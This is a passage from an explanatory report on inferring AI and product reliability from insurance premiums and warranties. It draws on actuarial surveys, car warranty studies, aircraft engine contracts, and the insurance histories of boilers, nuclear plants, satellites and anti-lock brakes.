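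Under either method, a small customer's premium mostly reflects the average for its class. If an insurer charges a customer with few claims far less than that average, the claims record can't be the reason. The insurer may have tested the system and judged it less risky than average, or it may have cut the price to win the business.

### When there are no failures to count

A new system may have no recorded failures. If it fails with probability *F* on each task and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when *n* × *F* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* tasks without a failure, an observer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

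By this rule, 3,000 tasks without a failure are enough to show that a system fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, but not fewer than one in 10,000. One customer's claim-free year is much weaker evidence, because a company that should expect 2 claims a year has a 14% chance of having none.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this arithmetic to automated cars. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

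Real fleets have crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far one that is 20% safer than human drivers must drive to show that it is safer.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to match humans | Miles to measure the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
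| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The 8.8-billion-mile figure is calculated the same way as the 1,082 claims. For 95% confidence and a 20% margin, the test needs (1.96/0.20)², or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileage in the last column would give a fleet that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, its chance of passing on deaths would be only 50%.

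Measuring a rate takes more miles as cars get safer, because there are fewer events to count, but proving that cars are safer than human drivers takes fewer miles as the improvement gets larger. A fleet only 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles to prove it using deaths, about 19 times as far as a fleet that is 20% safer. The comparison also treats the human rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Insurers can learn much sooner from frequent, minor losses, such as those that make up most of Waymo's claims counts. For AI agents, this works only if minor and severe failures have similar causes. A customer-service agent's wrong answers about opening hours may be little help in predicting its chance of leaking a customer database.

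### How claims data age

Customers often report claims months after the event, so every claims total needs a date. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) gives an example of 7,500 claims with $18.75 million of reported losses as of 18 months, an average of $2,500 per claim. Later reports can change both the number and the average. Suppose an AI agent causes 100 claims every quarter, but customers report only 60 of them before the quarter ends. The newest quarter will always appear to have 40% fewer claims than fully reported quarters. Actuaries correct for this using the reporting pattern of earlier years, which a new AI product doesn't have.

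Annual policies add a longer delay. Insurers set rates for policies they will sell in future, typically over the next 12 months, as a talk published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018) explains. Suppose an insurer sells one-year policies throughout 2025. These policies cover losses up to the end of 2026, and the average loss occurs around 1 January 2026. The insurer analyses the claims in early 2027 and introduces new rates in July 2027 for policies it will sell over the next year. The average loss under those policies occurs around July 2028, 30 months after the average loss in the data.

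Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles every four months. At that pace, it would double seven or eight times in 30 months. They therefore expect insurers' private claims data to lose its value quickly.

The credibility formulas cannot correct for this, because they assume that the underlying risk stays the same. OpenActTexts describes an extension, the Bühlmann-Straub method, for customers whose activity changes, such as a company whose fleet grows from 9 vehicles to 15. The method adjusts for the number of vehicles but still assumes that the risk per vehicle stays the same from year to year. An insurer could use it to adjust for an AI agent's growing number of tasks, but not for a model update that changes how often each task goes wrong.

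An insurer could discard claims from before a model update, but it would then have fewer claims to learn from. With 600 claims a year across all its AI customers, it can estimate claim frequency to within about 7% with 90% probability. If it uses only the four months since an update, it has about 200 claims and the margin grows to 12%, so it could easily miss a 10% improvement in the model.

### What insurers charge when they don't know the failure rate

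When data are too few or too old, insurers have to price a risk whose probability is ambiguous, meaning that evidence about it is scarce or experts disagree. Several surveys have compared the prices insurers quote for ambiguous and well-understood risks.

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, sent questionnaires to 1,165 North American actuaries and received prices from 463. The actuaries had to price a computer manufacturer's one-year warranty on a component that would cost $100 per repair. Each actuary received a best estimate of the failure probability (0.1%, 1% or 10%) and read either that all the experts agreed on it or that they disagreed and nobody should have confidence in it. Computers failed independently in some versions, while in others a manufacturing flaw meant that either all of them failed or none did, much as a fault in an AI model affects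 every copy.

The actuaries were to leave out expenses, so a price of $1 for each $1 of expected loss would have included no markup. Hogarth and Kunreuther's average ratios of expected loss to price correspond to the following prices.

| | Known probability | Ambiguous probability |
|---|---|---|
| Computers fail independently | $1.18 | $1.79 |
| All fail or none do | $1.67 | $2.78 |

Six other actuaries refused to insure at all, and five of them had the version with an ambiguous probability and a shared flaw.

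Standard economic theory explains only part of this pattern. Suppose one expert puts the chance of failure at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts them equally. For two computers that fail independently, the expected number of failures is 0.4, the same as with a known probability of 20%. But the variance is 0.34 instead of 0.32, so an insurer that dislikes risk should charge a little more. If the computers share a flaw and fail together, the average probability that both fail is still 20%. An insurer that maximises expected utility should then charge the same as if it knew that figure for certain, but the actuaries charged much more.

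A failure rate inferred from a premium can be far too high. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports how actuaries priced cover for 100,000 computers with a shared flaw and a 1% chance of failure. The median price was about $1.20 per computer when the probability was known and about $11 when it was ambiguous. Anyone who treated the $11 as the expected loss would estimate the chance of failure at 11%. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

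Some actuaries wrote their reasoning on the questionnaire. One calculated an expected loss of $0.10, wrote "want 20% hedge" and charged $0.12. In another scenario, an actuary multiplied an expected loss of $35,000 by a "conf factor" of 1.25 when the probability was ambiguous, and by 1 when it was known. Of the 70 who explained their answers, 30 worked out the expected loss and then charged more without saying how they chose the amount. Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) also conclude that insurers seem to rely on simple rules of thumb for ambiguous risks. An outsider could not look up a formula to work out how much these actuaries added to the expected loss.

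Underwriters responded in a similar way. Kunreuther and colleagues describe a survey that drew 171 questionnaires from 43 insurance companies. One scenario was a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from a leaking underground tank, an expected loss of $10,000. The average response implied a premium of $17,500 when both the probability and the size of the loss were known, $24,400 when only the size was uncertain, $27,000 when only the probability was, and $32,300 when both were. They add that an underwriter may not realise that the actuary has already raised the price for uncertainty, so if each adds 25%, the customer pays 56% more.

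The tank survey suggests that insurance for AI could become much cheaper without any improvement in AI. If insurers went from knowing little about an AI system to knowing its failure rate and typical losses, the premium could fall 46%, from $32,300 to $17,500, while the expected loss stayed at $10,000.

Reinsurers gave the most useful evidence on refusals. Only 123 of 1,390 returned a valid questionnaire, so Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some of them. The reinsurers said they would probably cover a risk on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact or if they could not judge the quality of their information. A reinsurer may therefore refuse to cover an AI developer because it distrusts what the developer has disclosed, not because it expects frequent failures.

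A later experiment supports an ambiguity charge less strongly than it first appears to. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise*, asked 80 US insurance professionals, most of them actuaries, to price cover for homes against flood, hurricane and fire, where each loss would cost $100,000. The average one-year premium was $1,281 when two modelling firms agreed on a 1% chance of a loss, $1,596 when both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and $1,668 when one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%.

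The simple average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, not 1%. An insurer that used it would expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, and would charge 25% more even if it didn't dislike ambiguity. The three premiums are 1.28, 1.28 and 1.33 times those expected losses, so averaging could explain almost all of the increase. Cabantous and colleagues ran a second test based on the simple average, but they calculated it as $1,125.

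In the two earlier studies, the best estimate was the same in the known and ambiguous versions, so they are better evidence that insurers charge for ambiguity itself. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, also found that the effect was strongest for unlikely losses, which suggests that it matters most for rare and severe AI failures. All these prices were hypothetical. Competition could reduce the charge in a real market, where insurers can lose customers by quoting too much. Hogarth and Kunreuther could not check this because they knew of no real policies that differed only in ambiguity.

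### Price changes with no change in reliability

Two policies for the same AI system can have very different prices because of their terms. In this example, the earlier system still has 2 claims a year averaging $20,000, with 90% of claims costing $5,000 and 10% costing $155,000. The next table keeps the risk loading at $25,000 and the expense and profit share at 35%. Its last column gives the claim frequency an outsider would infer by assuming the insurer pays $20,000 on every claim.

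| Terms for each claim | Insurer's expected payout | Premium | Inferred claims a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $40,000 | $100,000 | 2 |
| $5,000 deductible | $30,000 | $84,600 | 1.5 |
| $50,000 limit | $19,000 | $67,700 | 0.95 |
| Both | $10,000 | $53,800 | 0.5 |

The true frequency is 2 in every row. With a $5,000 deductible, the insurer pays only one claim every five years on average, so its payment records would also make the system look safer than it is.

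Competition lowers prices by reducing insurers' profits and by steering customers to the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk. Suppose three insurers estimate that the system will cause 1.5, 2 and 2.5 claims a year, and the true number is 2. The first can offer the lowest price and will probably win the customer, but it has underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse. The price the customer pays will then tend to understate the failure rate. Hogarth and Kunreuther note that experienced insurers may add a surcharge to protect themselves, especially when the probability is ambiguous. An outsider who doesn't know whether they have done so can't tell which way the price is biased.

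Premiums also follow a cycle that depends on insurers' capital, which backs their policies. At the time of the surveys, US regulators looked more closely at a company whose premiums exceeded three times its capital. An insurer with $100 million in capital could sell policies worth $300 million in premiums before drawing that scrutiny, but only $210 million after a hurricane that cost it $30 million. Insurers short of capital raise prices and turn customers away, which the industry calls a hard market. Prices fall again in a soft market, when capital is plentiful and insurers compete for business.

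In the mid-1980s, liability insurance for US businesses rose steeply in price and covered less, and many businesses could not buy it at all. Kunreuther and colleagues cite Winter, who attributes much of this to a shortage of capital after heavy losses. They also cite Doherty and Posey, who suggest that insurers ration cover most in the lines where future claims are hardest to estimate. AI insurance would be one of those lines, so its prices might fluctuate more than most.

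Comparing two premiums avoids some of these problems. Suppose the same insurer charges two companies $100,000 and $80,000 in the same month, for identical terms and the same amount of AI work. If it adds the same risk loading to both, their expected losses differ by $13,000 after the 35% share is taken out of the $20,000 price difference. At $20,000 per claim, that is a difference of 0.65 claims a year, whatever the loading is. If it instead loads each price in proportion to the expected loss, as some of the actuaries did, the second company's expected loss is 20% lower. Either way, the outsider can tell which company the insurer considers safer.

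Comparisons over time are harder. A forecaster can compare the change in an AI premium with the change in the same insurer's price for ordinary professional liability, which removes the part of the cycle that affects both. But if Doherty and Posey are right, AI premiums will still rise faster than ordinary ones in a hard market, and that difference could be mistaken for a decline in AI reliability.

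## Field studies of warranties and measured reliability

Consumer warranties allow a fairly direct test of the signalling theory, because sellers publish the terms and independent organisations rate the reliability of the same products. Researchers have compared warranty terms with reliability since the 1970s, mostly for appliances and cars sold in the United States. They disagree about whether products with longer warranties are more reliable.

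### Appliances and other household goods

Wiener (1985), in *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?*, compared warranties on appliances and motor vehicles with ratings in *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products and surveys their owners. Products with better warranties tended to have better reliability ratings. Kelley (1988), in *An investigation of consumer product warranties as market signals*, also found a link, using warranties from before and after the Magnuson-Moss Act, a 1975 law that made US sellers state their warranty terms clearly. But three similar studies published between 1978 and 1981, including one by Priest, had found no evidence that warranties accurately signal reliability.

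Owners' reports also reflect how carefully people use a product, so moral hazard could have hidden a real link between warranties and build quality. The ratings were public, so even where Wiener and Kelley found a link, a shopper who had already read the magazine may have learned nothing more from the warranty.

Retailers give manufacturers another reason to keep warranties short. *Crossed signals* analyses ten years of brand shares for appliances and electronics at one major retailer. It concludes that independent retailers tend to promote brands with shorter manufacturer warranties, because customers of those brands are more likely to buy the shop's own extended service contract. A reliable brand could therefore lose sales by offering a long warranty, and might choose a short one instead.

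### Cars

By the early 1990s, economists had noticed that better cars in the American market tended to have weaker warranties. In *Warranty, quality and price in the US automobile market*, Douglas, Glennon and Lane (1993) tried to explain this pattern with Cooper and Ross's model, in which both the maker and the owner affect how often a product fails.

Later data show a similar but very weak pattern. *Services in Manufacturing Industries* (Guajardo Andrades, 2012) compared car brands sold in the United States from 2001 to 2007. It measured quality with J.D. Power surveys, which count the problems owners report in their first 90 days. In 2004, brands ranged from 87 problems per 100 cars for Lexus to 173 for Hummer. Brands with longer powertrain warranties, which cover the engine and transmission, had slightly more problems. The correlation was 0.13, so differences in warranty length accounted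 for less than 2% of the variation in problems. If warranty length and problem counts both followed a bell curve, the brand with the longer warranty would have more problems in about 54% of pairs.

The survey does not match the warranty well. A powertrain warranty lasts for years, while the survey covers three months and includes complaints about controls that work but are awkward to use. A brand with durable engines could therefore score badly.

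Guajardo Andrades also found that buyers valued extra warranty cover more when the car was of lower quality, which might lead makers of worse cars to offer longer warranties. Buyers would pay a median of about $850 for each extra year of cover. The published version, *Service Competition and Product Quality in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, reports the same figure. The two-seller example assumed that good and bad sellers gain the same amount from a guarantee. If the bad seller gains more because its customers worry more about breakdowns, it may offer the guarantee despite its higher costs.

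Chu and Chintagunta (2011), in *An empirical test of warranty theories*, tested four explanations for warranties in the US markets for cars and computer servers. They found evidence that warranties insure cautious customers and let sellers charge different customers different prices, but no evidence that warranties signal quality or give makers an incentive to improve it.

Chu and Chintagunta's test for cars used three *Consumer Reports* measures: an overall quality score out of 100, an accident-avoidance score and a reliability forecast for new models. Lázár (2014) explains in *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties* that cars with longer powertrain warranties had better overall scores and better predicted reliability, but that this link disappeared once Chu and Chintagunta controlled for the manufacturer. The initial link differs in sign from the J.D. Power result, possibly because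 Chu and Chintagunta also took account of price and other features of the cars.

The link between warranty length and reliability disappears after controlling for the manufacturer, but that control also removes most of the differences in warranties. BMW gave all 23 of its models in the data the same length of warranty, and Audi and Mercedes-Benz also used one length each. The test therefore had little chance of finding a signal within a brand. Warranties might still distinguish one manufacturer from another, but even then, a forecaster who already knows the manufacturers' records would gain little from them. The reliability measure was also a magazine's forecast, which is weaker evidence than a count of breakdowns.

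Server warranties varied even less. Lázár reports that different manufacturers offered warranties of similar length and did not change them as the products improved. Manufacturers still profited from the warranties by offering several lengths and charging extra to customers who wanted longer cover. When *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties in the U.S. Server Market* (Chu and Chintagunta, 2009) simulated a market in which every server had the same two-year warranty, manufacturers' profits fell to 86% of their actual level.

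Carmakers with high or low reliability scores tend to offer longer warranties than those in the middle, according to a University of South Carolina summary of *Warranty Length, Product Reliability, and Secondary Markets* (2022). A simple correlation could miss this pattern. The paper proposes that it depends partly on whether carmakers buy back their used cars. If the pattern is right, a car with a long warranty is less likely to be of average reliability, but it could be either very reliable or very unreliable.

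### How buyers interpret a warranty

Boulding and Kirmani (1993), in *A Consumer-Side Experimental Examination of Signaling Theory*, varied a warranty's length and scope and the conditions under which it should work as a signal, then asked people to judge the product's quality. People generally responded as the theory assumes. A better warranty raised their opinion of a product from a credible firm, but it did not help a firm with little credibility and could even lower their opinion of its product. Participants evidently considered whether the firm would honour its promise. The experiment had no record of product failures to compare with their judgements, so it cannot show whether real warranties are accurate.

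Evidence from actual purchases also suggests that buyers treat warranties as signals. Choi (2006), in *Consumers' perception of a warranty as a signal of quality*, used a survey of 52,361 American households from 1998 to 2002, of which 1,173 had bought a new car. Buyers were more likely to choose a car with a longer warranty. Choi tested whether this was only because cautious people like insurance, using the share of income each household spent on car insurance as a rough measure of caution. The data gave only weak support for that explanation.

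Lázár describes a later version of this research by Choi and Ishii, which found that warranty length mattered more for cars that *Consumer Reports* had not rated, and much less for brands the household already knew. Buyers seem to rely on warranties most when they have little other information. *Warranty Signalling and Reputation* predicts that the less reliable newcomer may offer the longer warranty in that situation, so buyers could be relying on warranties when they are most misleading.

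### Hyundai's ten-year warranty

Hyundai was a newcomer of this kind. In 1998 its powertrain warranty was two years longer than Honda's, but Choi and Ishii estimated that this was too little to make up for Honda's better reputation. In 1999 Hyundai extended the warranty from 5 years or 60,000 miles to 10 years or 100,000 miles. Choi reports that Hyundai's share of the US market later rose from 1.1% to 4%.

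By 2004, about five years after it extended its warranty, Hyundai was among the better brands in J.D. Power's survey of new cars, close to Toyota. Five years would be a long wait for a good public score if Hyundai extended the warranty because it knew its cars were improving.

The 2004 score is weak evidence for that story because it describes different cars from the ones Hyundai guaranteed in 1999. The 1999 cars were five years old by 2004, with up to half of their warranty left. A fairer test would follow their engines and transmissions for the full ten years. Even a dependability survey of three-year-old cars could not have included any sold under the new terms until about 2002.

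The warranty could also have been profitable without reliable cars. Suppose a Hyundai buyer valued each of the five extra years at $850, or $4,250 in total, and a major repair cost $3,000. Hyundai would have broken even at 1.4 extra repairs per car. If its buyers, who were choosing cheaper cars, valued the cover at half as much, it would have broken even at 0.7. On these assumptions, the warranty implied only that Hyundai expected fewer than about seven major repairs for every ten cars during the extra cover, which excludes a terrible car but still allows a mediocre one.

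Hyundai's cars could have improved after the warranty for two other reasons. The warranty may have made poor quality so expensive that Hyundai had to fix it, in which case the warranty caused the improvement rather than revealing one already under way. Or Hyundai may have offered the warranty to win customers while improving its cars for unrelated reasons.

Other carmakers' decisions suggest that marketing often determines the length of a warranty. Kia adopted the same ten-year terms in 2001 and Mitsubishi did so in 2004, after which warranty length no longer distinguished the three brands. Volkswagen cut its warranty from ten years to five in 2002. Ford and Chrysler gave reasons for their changes that were unrelated to how often their cars broke down. When Ford lengthened its warranty in 2007, a spokesperson said some people had not been considering Ford because competitors offered more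 cover. Chrysler lengthened its warranty for 2008 models, then shortened it in 2009 after finding that buyers valued it less than the company had hoped.

### Aircraft engines and contracts that pay for working hours

A guarantee can change reliability as well as reveal it, and the most detailed evidence comes from aircraft engines. Rolls-Royce offers airlines two kinds of maintenance contract. Under a time-and-materials contract, the airline pays for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work, so Rolls-Royce earns more when engines fail. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays for each hour the aircraft flies, and Rolls-Royce covers the cost of repairs.

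Customers could respond by treating their engines worse, as in the theory of double moral hazard. Guajardo Andrades studied 763 engines between July 2002 and July 2007. The main analysis measured the average flying hours between unplanned removals for repair, and covered the 305 engines, belonging to 48 customers, that had at least one such removal. The estimated size of the contract's effect depends heavily on the method.

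| Method | Extra flying hours under performance-based contracts |
|---|---|
| Simple averages | 559 |
| Adjusted for recorded differences between engines and customers | 30 |
| Also adjusted for who chooses which contract | 2,525 |

The last adjustment deals with adverse selection. An airline that works its engines hard expects more repairs, so it has more to gain from a contract under which Rolls-Royce pays for them. Guajardo Andrades first predicted each customer's choice of contract from the size and variety of its fleet, whether it was American, and how long the engine model had been on the market. The second step used the gap between predicted and actual choices to correct for unrecorded habits that affect both the choice and the failure rate. The estimates implied that, without performance-based contracts, the engines under them would have failed sooner than the rest, and that this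 difference had hidden most of the contracts' benefit.

The corrected 95% confidence interval is 882 to 4,168 extra hours, and the average for all the engines is 6,456 hours. Guajardo Andrades estimates the improvement at 25% to 40% across several versions of the model, which is equivalent to 20% to 29% fewer unplanned removals per flying hour.

Some of the improvement came from more planned maintenance. Engines under performance-based contracts averaged 0.56 planned removals over the five years, compared with 0.35 for the others. When Guajardo Andrades left planned removals out of the calculation, the estimated effect rose to 2,968 hours, so planned removals account for roughly 15% of the effect. The rest is consistent with more careful work at each visit, such as replacing parts before they fail, though the data do not record what the mechanics did.

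The correction for selection is also the study's main weakness. Every characteristic that predicts the choice of contract could also affect reliability, and all of them appear in both steps. The method can separate the effect of the contract from the effect of selection only by assuming that the unrecorded habits follow a particular statistical distribution. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate of 2,525 hours could be far off. Failures were also rare (82% of the 305 engines had only one unplanned removal), and the study had no records from before and after a customer changed contracts. A different method that included all 763 engines gave similar results but could not correct for selection as rigorously. The contracts probably improved reliability, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

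### The average link, and software that changes after sale

Across these studies, longer warranties are only weakly linked to better reliability on average. The link is positive in some studies of household goods, slightly negative in simple comparisons of cars, and undetectable among cars once the comparison accounts for the manufacturer. A forecaster who already knows a manufacturer's record should hardly change their reliability estimate after learning how long its warranty is. The amount a company pays in warranty claims per product sold would be better evidence, because it depends on actual failures as well as the warranty's terms.

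When a seller keeps updating its software, a guarantee is a different signal from a warranty on these products and needs different research to test it. A car sold in 1999 with a ten-year warranty was still the same car in 2009, apart from wear and repairs, but a software guarantee may outlast the version the seller had in mind when it set the terms. To compare a guarantee with measured reliability, researchers would need to know which version each describes. A reliability rating from before a major update might be useless.

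Updates also let a software company correct a fault in every copy at once, whereas a carmaker has to repair cars one at a time. A guarantee that pays for continuing performance, like the engine contracts, should therefore have a stronger effect on software than a warranty has on a product whose quality is fixed at the factory.

That effect would be hard to find by comparing customers who have a guarantee with those who don't. Rolls-Royce could look after one airline's engines better than another's, so Guajardo Andrades could compare the two contracts. If a software company improves a shared product because some customers have a guarantee, the customers without one benefit too. The two groups would have the same failure rate even if the guarantee had caused the whole improvement. Researchers would have to compare the company's failure rates before and after it introduced the guarantee, or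 compare them with those of rivals that offered none.

They would also need to count the work the software no longer does. For engines, more planned removals reduced unplanned ones but increased scheduled time out of service. A software company can similarly reduce its payouts by blocking difficult tasks or passing them to a person. If it blocks the hardest 10% of tasks and those caused half of all failures, the failure rate on the remaining tasks falls by about 44%, even though the software is no better at any of them.

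## How insurers priced earlier new technologies

An insurer's decisions might be better evidence of reliability than a carmaker's warranty, because a carmaker may lengthen a warranty to attract buyers, while an insurer doesn't profit from selling the product it covers. Steam boilers, nuclear reactors, satellites, anti-lock brakes and corporate computer networks were all once new to insurers, and many of their early decisions can now be checked against later losses.

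### Steam boilers and electrical goods

In the 1850s, American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer Sultana killed more than 1,800 people. Most people dismissed explosions as acts of God, and industrialists assumed they would lose a boiler and one or two workers from time to time.

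Members of the Polytechnic Club, a discussion group in Hartford, Connecticut, thought that inspectors could make boilers safer. As Munich Re explains, they reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected. It would also guarantee the quality of the inspection, since a careless inspector's employer would have to pay for any resulting explosion. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling inspection and insurance together in 1866.

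Hartford could therefore learn about each boiler directly instead of relying on the average for all boilers. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed one of the company's early monthly reports, which covered February. Hartford's inspectors made 180 visits that month and examined 332 boilers. They looked inside only 84, about a quarter, and tested 18 with hydraulic pressure. Inspection later became a much larger business. An actuarial paper, *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, lists the defects inspectors found in 1915, including 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale.

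The same paper reports that inspection lowered the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. It warns that an insurer that tried to cut inspection spending substantially would risk a large proportional increase in its losses. This evidence comes from people in the business. Engineers were also building better boilers during those decades, which could have lowered the ratio, as could higher premiums. Comparing the explosion rates of insured and uninsured boilers would provide stronger evidence, although owners who welcomed inspectors were probably more careful to begin with.

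Hartford's willingness to insure a boiler after looking inside it was good evidence about that boiler but poor evidence about boilers in general, because the company's customers had to fix defects that other owners never heard about.

Fire insurers handled electrical goods differently, by funding a small testing laboratory in Chicago in 1894. The laboratory, run by the electrical engineer William Merrill, became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested products for fire risk and published lists of those that passed, so outsiders could read the results instead of inferring them from a premium. But a product that passed had met a standard in a laboratory, which is closer to passing a benchmark than to being used for years without a fire.

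### Nuclear power

Insurers had almost no accidents to study when commercial nuclear power began in the United States. In 1957 they formed pools that together offered about $60 million of liability cover for a nuclear plant. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the damages from an accident at $560 million. The federal government covered whatever private insurance did not, up to the cap, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. The amount private insurers offered was about 11% of the cap.

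The limit is an unusually clear signal of how much risk insurers would accept. According to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool's present-day successor, the Act requires plant operators to have as much liability cover as private insurers will sell. Without this requirement, a low limit might only mean that customers didn't want to pay for more.

The limit's implications for reactor safety are much less clear. An insurer could think a disaster extremely unlikely and still refuse to promise $560 million, because one payment of that size might ruin the company. Insurers' reluctance to cover ambiguous risks, which the surveys of actuaries found, could have produced the same limit.

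Insurers were not noticeably more willing to take on nuclear risk after more than 20 years of operating experience. American Nuclear Insurers lists increases in the coverage limit to $110 million, $125 million and $140 million before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Consumer prices rose about 2.6-fold between 1957 and 1979, so the $140 million limit was worth slightly less than the original $60 million.

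The Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown, cost the liability pools about $71 million in claims and litigation, roughly half of the $140 million available, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Courts resolved the last of the litigation in 2003. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* reports that a pool of insurers also paid the operator $300 million for damage to the plant. Harm to the public, the risk that had worried Congress, therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the insured loss. The pool later raised its liability limit to $160 million, and eventually to $300 million. Because these increases followed a serious accident, a higher limit is not reliable evidence that reactors had become safer.

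The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that no US nuclear incident since 1957 has caused public damage above the primary layer of insurance. The frequent, expensive accidents that the $60 million limit could have been read as forecasting therefore did not happen. The record is much weaker evidence about the disasters that insurers feared most. The Act now covers 95 reactors, which would accumulate 3,800 reactor-years if they all ran for 40 years. By the rule of three, that many reactor-years without an accident above the primary layer would show with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than once in about 1,270 reactor-years, or once every 13 years across 95 reactors.

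An insurer in 1957 that feared one such accident in every 10,000 reactor-years would have expected fewer than one in the whole period. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led to tens of billions of dollars in compensation, which shows that a limit in the tens of millions was not absurd. The American record alone is not enough to determine whether American insurers were too cautious or their customers were lucky.

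### Satellites

Satellite insurance premiums are easier to convert into expected failure rates, because the insurer knows how much it will pay if a rocket explodes. It quotes a rate as a percentage of the insured value, usually for the launch and the first year in orbit. A rate of 7% implies that the insurer expects fewer than 7 in 100 satellites to fail, if each failure destroys the whole satellite.

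Insurers charged too little for satellite insurance in the late 1990s. *Estimating Satellite Insurance Liabilities*, an actuarial paper, says that satellite insurance was profitable over the 20 years to 1998 but that profit margins had shrunk as rates fell. According to the consultancy Futron (2002), the rate for a launch and 12 months in orbit reached a low of 7% in 1998. Estimated losses for 1998 and 1999 exceeded $2.25 billion, compared with $1.37 billion in premiums. Insurers had expected most losses to happen at launch, but failures in orbit caused 69% of the 1998 losses.

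Insurers raised their rates after these losses. The average rate was around 15% in 2001, according to the FAA's *Quarterly Launch Report* (2002), and about 16% in 2002, according to Futron. A forecaster who relied on rates would have been most optimistic about satellites just before the worst losses, and most pessimistic only after those losses were widely known.

Scarcer capital, as in any hard market, contributed to the increase from 7% to 16%, so the increase does not mean that insurers thought failures had become more than twice as likely. Futron reports that capacity for space insurance fell from $1.3 billion in 1999 to about $900 million in 2002. Even claims from outside the space industry can reduce that capacity. A trade article makes a stronger claim in its title, *Satellite Insurance Rates Driven by Capacity, Not Track Record*.

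Rates then fell again. SpaceNews reported a drop of around 30% since 2005, which it linked to a relative lack of major failures, and put the average for a launch and first year at 11% to 12%. By 2019, rates for the most trusted rockets were far below that. New losses then pushed rates back up. A Vega rocket failed in July 2019, destroying the Falcon Eye-1 satellite, and by late 2021 launch rates were up to three times their 2019 level, according to Commercial Risk's *Satellite insurance sees rates soar as losses grow* (2021). Kunstadter (2022), of the insurer AXA XL, showed that rates had returned to their 2011 to 2014 levels. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, rates were trending downwards in 2023 until two expensive satellites, Viasat-3 F1 and Inmarsat-6 F2, failed after launch.

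Insurance rates are much more useful for comparing different rockets at the same time. SpaceNews (2019) published rates from the data company Seradata for insuring a launch and the first year in orbit.

| Rocket | Rate in 2016 | Rate in early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | 3.25% | 2.75% |
| Falcon 9 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Proton | About 10% | About 10% |

Kunstadter put the long-term failure rate at about 4% for launches after a rocket family's first ten. Insurers evidently considered Ariane 5 and Falcon 9 safer than average, since their premium rates were below 4% even though they also covered the first year in orbit. Falcon 9 then made more than 300 launches by the end of 2024 with one failure in flight, so insurers were right to cut its premium rate and could have cut it further.

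But insurers had little private information about these rockets' records. Falcon 9 lost a cargo mission in 2015 and a satellite in a launch-pad explosion in 2016, then made many successful flights that anyone could count. The insurance rates add to this public evidence of reliability only if underwriters learned more from engineering briefings than the public did, and the published averages cannot show whether they did.

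The difference in premium rates between launch companies can be smaller than their records suggest. Over one five-year period, Arianespace launches accounted for 31% of the value insured and 27% of the premiums, according to *Satellite Insurance Rates Driven by Capacity*. Its customers therefore paid about 18% less per dollar insured than everyone else's. Insurers collected nearly $3.5 billion for launches in those years and paid $835 million for launch failures, or 24 cents per dollar of premium, though they also paid for failures in orbit. Premiums were so far above launch losses that the rate would have greatly overstated how often launches failed.

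### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the brakes many times a second so the wheels don't lock and the driver can still steer. Insurers encouraged carmakers to fit them, and some gave discounts to customers who had them. USAA, then the fifth-largest car insurer in the United States, took 5% to 10% off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers Doubt Value of Anti-Lock Brakes* (1995). If USAA based the discount on expected claims, it expected those cars to cost 5% to 10% less to insure.

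State Farm, the largest car insurer, gave a discount only in New York, New Jersey and Florida, where the law required one, so those discounts are not evidence of its opinion. Its refusal to give one elsewhere is more useful evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion from USAA's discount.

In January 1994 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, published a comparison of the same car models with and without anti-lock brakes. It found no difference in the frequency of claims or the average payment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study*. Ford and General Motors defended the brakes, and carmakers complained that the sample was very small.

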